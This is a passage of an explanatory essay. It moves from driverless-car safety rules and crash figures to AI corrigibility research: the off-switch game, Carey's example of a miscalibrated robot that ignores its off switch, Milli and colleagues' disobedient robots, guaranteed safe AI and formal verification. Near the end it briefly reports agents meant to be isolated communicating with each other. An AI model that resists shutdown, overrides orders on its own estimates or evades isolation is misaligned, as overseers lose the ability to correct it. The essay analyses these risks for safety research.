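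Waymo has placed a similar restriction on freeway driving. After its cars drove into construction zones that spring, it updated the software to recognise such zones better and give them more priority over other hazards. Every affected vehicle had the update by 29 June, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). But Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eleven more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo has now taken its cars off freeways while it works on a remedy.

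To follow the ban, a car needs to know only which road it is on, and doesn't have to recognise cones or signs. Its map and sensors can identify the road far more reliably than they can interpret an unfamiliar construction site. The rules in Tempe and San Francisco depended on classifications that were hard to make just when they mattered. But the ban also prevents the freeway trips that would have gone well.

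### Crash rates and missing counts

These incidents are a small and unrepresentative sample of the driving these cars do. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company said its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians was one twelfth of the human rate. If these figures are even roughly right, a car can have some faulty rules and still be much safer than a human driver.

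Both figures come from Waymo, however, and any such comparison depends on matching the roads and conditions in which people and driverless cars travel. The figures also measure the whole car, including its sensors, networks, maps, rules and limits on where it may drive. We therefore can't tell from a low crash rate whether a particular rule helps. The rate can be low even with a harmful rule, if the situation in which the rule fails is rare enough.

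The figures in the school bus case are not enough to judge the rule. In its first investigation, NHTSA reported that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The 12 citations fell within roughly seven weeks, which works out to about one per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles involved no school bus. An investigator would need to know how often the cars met a stopped bus and how often they waited correctly. The number of citations is also a poor measure of violations, since police don't see all of them.

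It is even harder to find out how often the same rules prevented harm, because companies don't file recall reports when a car pulls over safely after a scrape or moves aside to let a bus through. Engineers could estimate these benefits by replaying recorded trips in simulation with and without a rule, then counting the collisions it prevented and those it caused.

Uber's experience with its one-second delay comes closest to such a test. The worry about false alarms was reasonable, because needless hard braking could have caused more rear-end collisions. Of the 37 crashes and incidents Uber's test cars had in the 18 months before Tempe, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. When Uber removed the delay, it reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result does not show how much the delay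 had helped at 45 mph.

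## Safety arguments for AI that assume a correct model

Uber relied on a person to take over when its software failed. AI safety researchers have asked whether a more capable machine would allow that, since a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off before reaching it. Some propose making the machine unsure of what people want, so that it has a reason to let them intervene. Others want a mathematical proof that its actions are safe. Both arguments depend on a model of people or of the world that can be wrong.

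### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, which here means any autonomous system. The robot has a plan but doesn't know how valuable the plan is to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

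Suppose the robot believes that the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which. Being off is worth 0. The robot's options then have these expected values:

act: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

switch itself off: 0

wait: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human chooses rationally, it is never worse for the robot to wait for the human's decision than to take the alternatives, because the human blocks the plan only when it is harmful. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or harmful.

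Real people make mistakes, so let e be the chance that the human misjudges a plan, whether the plan is good or bad, and let p be the robot's confidence that its plan is good. Acting is then worth 2p − 1, and waiting is worth p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e. Waiting is better only if p is less than 1 − e, so the robot defers when the human's chance of being right is higher than its own confidence in the plan. If people are wrong 10% of the time, the robot waits when it is 85% sure of its plan and acts when it is 95% sure.

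Now suppose engineers make the robot certain, wrongly, that the plan is worth +1, and it believes that people mistakenly stop good plans 10% of the time. The robot values waiting at 0.9 and acting at 1, so it acts, even if the plan is really worth −1. Seeing someone reach for the switch would not change its estimate of the plan, because it would treat that as one of those mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of a plan's value has reason to wait only if the human is perfectly rational.

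Deferring isn't always right, though. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the human's choices are noisy, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's approval to the plan's value) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

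Greater uncertainty increases the first term, but in simulations the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to wait and less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The original paper left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

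### A robot that misunderstands its owner

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and uses them to estimate how much its owner cares about each of several features of an action. The robot then does whatever its estimate favours, even if the owner ordered something else. With a correct model, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better if the owner sometimes gives bad orders.

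A missing feature can reverse this. Suppose a delivery robot can take routes of 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and time is the only feature in its model. Its owner orders the 20-minute route because the other two pass a hospital ward at night. In the robot's model, the 10-minute route is best if the owner likes short trips, and the 30-minute route is best if the owner likes long ones. The 20-minute route isn't best under any preference about time, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and never follows it.

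In simulations, robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features were more obedient than robots with the correct model, and they still eventually learned to do as well as possible. The toy problem has the same asymmetry, since fitting can set an unneeded constant to zero but can't remove the error caused by forcing the line through the origin.

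Some errors were harmless. If the robot uses maximum likelihood, choosing the preferences that make the owner's orders most probable, a wrong belief about how often the owner makes mistakes only multiplies all its estimates by the same factor, so the action it ranks first stays the same. For the robot that is optimal under a perfect model, the top-ranked action may change, because that robot combines the orders with prior beliefs that don't rescale in the same way.

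Milli and colleagues also devised a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen only that order. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features would have followed nearly all of them. If the robot would have disobeyed many of them, it continues to follow orders. The test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

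### A sign error in the reward

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered an error that this kind of test can miss. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the off-switch game.) A robot chooses between two paths. The value of one depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the human knows. One robot in ten has a sign error in its formula for that value:

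| Path | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain path, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Uncertain path, value with the sign error | 2 | 54 |
| Safe path | 1 | 1 |

The faulty robot always takes the uncertain path, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game across all games. Even if the human earned the maximum of 2 in every other game, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

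An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects 2 or 54 from continuing, so it ignores the switch. It is uncertain about θ, as it should be according to the off-switch argument, but every possibility it considers contains the same error.

Carey then tried programming the robot to obey shutdown orders regardless of its estimates. The human can order the safe path and then a shutdown, which earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if there is a route on which the switch doesn't work, a faulty robot will take it. Carey tried two ways to remove that incentive:

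- A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too, so they achieve nothing.
- A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the switch costs a little. It fails if avoiding the switch brings a small gain, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

The test for missing features can also fail. Suppose a person repeatedly picks the better of two actions, but the robot's software records both as the same action. The robot predicts the person's choices perfectly, so it passes a test based on those predictions, but it then performs the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the robot would never obey a shutdown order.

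*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this approach to shutdown is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argued, or a bug, as Carey argued. But the two papers partly agree. Carey accepts that the original theorems hold when the model is right. Milli and colleagues accept that a wrong model can make a robot worse than an obedient one, and they recommend using richer models and erring on the side of obedience until the models improve.

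They disagree about how much of the system must work correctly for the off switch to work. Carey's case seems stronger, because people need an off switch most when something else has already failed. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove, even if the system's values are wrong. He thinks such a system could be built within the same framework, but does not give a design.

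*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests experimenting with mechanisms other than uncertainty about rewards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes scoring safety separately and ranking those scores above the task score. If a single total gives 100 points for obeying a shutdown order, a task worth 101 points outweighs obeying it. Ranking the scores prevents this, but it can't correct mistakes in the safety scores themselves. If a dangerous action gets the same safety score as a harmless one, the task score decides whether the system takes it.

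### Wrong models of human choice

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people value from their choices, so it needs a model of how values lead to choices. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied what happens when this model is wrong, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that many inverse reinforcement learning methods are highly sensitive to their assumptions about people.

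A common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, choosing A over B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d/β))

where d is how much more they value A, and β is how noisy their choices are. Consider someone who wants to quit smoking but lights up on 90% of occasions. With β = 1, the machine infers that this person values smoking more than abstaining by ln 9, or about 2.2. Changing β changes the size of that number but not its sign, so the protection that Milli and colleagues found does not help. The mistake is in the kind of irrationality assumed, and recording more cigarettes only makes the machine surer of it.

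Even a correct model of how people choose may not be enough to infer their values. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data cannot determine a person's values, however much data there is. Someone who always takes the train instead of a plane might love trains or fear flying. A travel assistant that has seen only those choices can't distinguish the two, so it has no basis for deciding whether to book a flight when the trains are on strike.

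### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes putting a three-part check between an AI system and the world. A *world model* describes mathematically the effects the system's outputs would have. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the output meets the specification according to the world model. The AI system can remain a black box because the verifier must approve its outputs.

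Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't rule out failures nobody has thought to test for. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They would keep such tests, but they argue that safety-critical AI systems should also have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

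Like the guarantee of a drone's safety filter, the result holds only as far as the model does. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate this with a simple formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that someone has proved safe will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million and 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The proof is equally valid in both cases, so the value of ε has to come from evidence about the world.

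In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on working out directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also criticises a related proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans, which would require far more knowledge of biology than anyone has.

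Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and they give three answers:

- The world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
- An AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous must live in a world that is predictable enough to model.
- Every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least writes them down.

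The last answer is good, because outsiders can challenge an assumption only if they can see it. The second is weaker, because a system needs to predict the results of only one working plan to do harm, but a proof of safety has to cover everything that might go wrong.

Nora Ammann, who works on the British programme described below, develops the first answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. An inexact world model can still support a proof. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself, and a proof based on that limit holds for every value below 50. Engineers call such a model a *sound over-approximation*, because it includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, by listing things a person might do and proving safety for all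 of them.

It is hard to choose which behaviours the model should allow. Suppose a driverless car's world model allows a pedestrian to move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction. Someone standing 1.5 metres from the car's lane could be in it within half a second. To stop in that time with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car can't be going faster than 3.5 metres per second, or about 8 mph. A proof based on this model would require the car to slow to that speed beside every busy pavement. If the engineers assume instead that people cross only at crosswalks, the car can drive normally, but the proof no longer covers people who cross elsewhere, as the woman in Tempe did.

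In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the idea that anyone could find over-approximations that are both sound and useful. Another commenter asked how anyone would make one for human psychology, to prove that an AI system would not manipulate people. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, answered the talk's criticism about DNA by saying that the machine would only have to check each sequence against a list that a biosafety board had approved. That is much easier to prove, but safety then depends on the board's list.

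Dalrymple and colleagues also want software to watch the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and to hand control to a simpler backup if it finds any. Hatfield-Dodds objected that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but the guarantee assumes that the world model is correct, which is a good reason to keep checking it. The harder problem is that monitoring detects only errors that show up in the observations. Fock's simulated heat sensor, for example, had a diffusion rate 30% off, and its predictions still looked fine.

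### The British programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

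In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple thought general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

In 2026 Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme will not hold its planned second round of funding for physical applications and will concentrate on cybersecurity. First-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue. The revised plan says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

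ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to any failure to build world models. Still, the programme is moving towards problems where a world model is easier to get right. People designed computers and wrote down how they should behave, but no such specification exists for pedestrians or patients. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people audit them.

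### What proofs now deliver

Proofs about software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

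People have to read the statement that was proved, but they don't have to read the proof, because a short program can check each step. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that such a checker may need only a few hundred lines of code.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude's task was to turn these tests into proofs that cover every permitted input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that a program started from any of the 239 test entry points with an input smaller than 64 MB finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

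The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One bug, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. Trying to prove a false statement about a program can therefore be useful, because the attempt fails where the program is wrong.

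The guarantee holds only under the conditions in the statement. The proofs do not cover a file of 65 MB, or a part of the library that the tests never call. They apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors and run in a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system. Most laptops and phones use other types of processor, which run different compiled code. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

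Finishing without crashing is also a limited property, because a currency converter that gets every sum wrong can still have it. For some software, Claude proved more. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. Such a proof is possible because someone had already written down exactly what the software should do.

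Engineers can enforce some of these conditions. For example, a program can guarantee that the assumption about size holds by refusing any file of 64 MB or more. Assumptions about what AI agents can do are harder to enforce. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that test agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated. A proof that considered each agent separately would not have covered what they did together.
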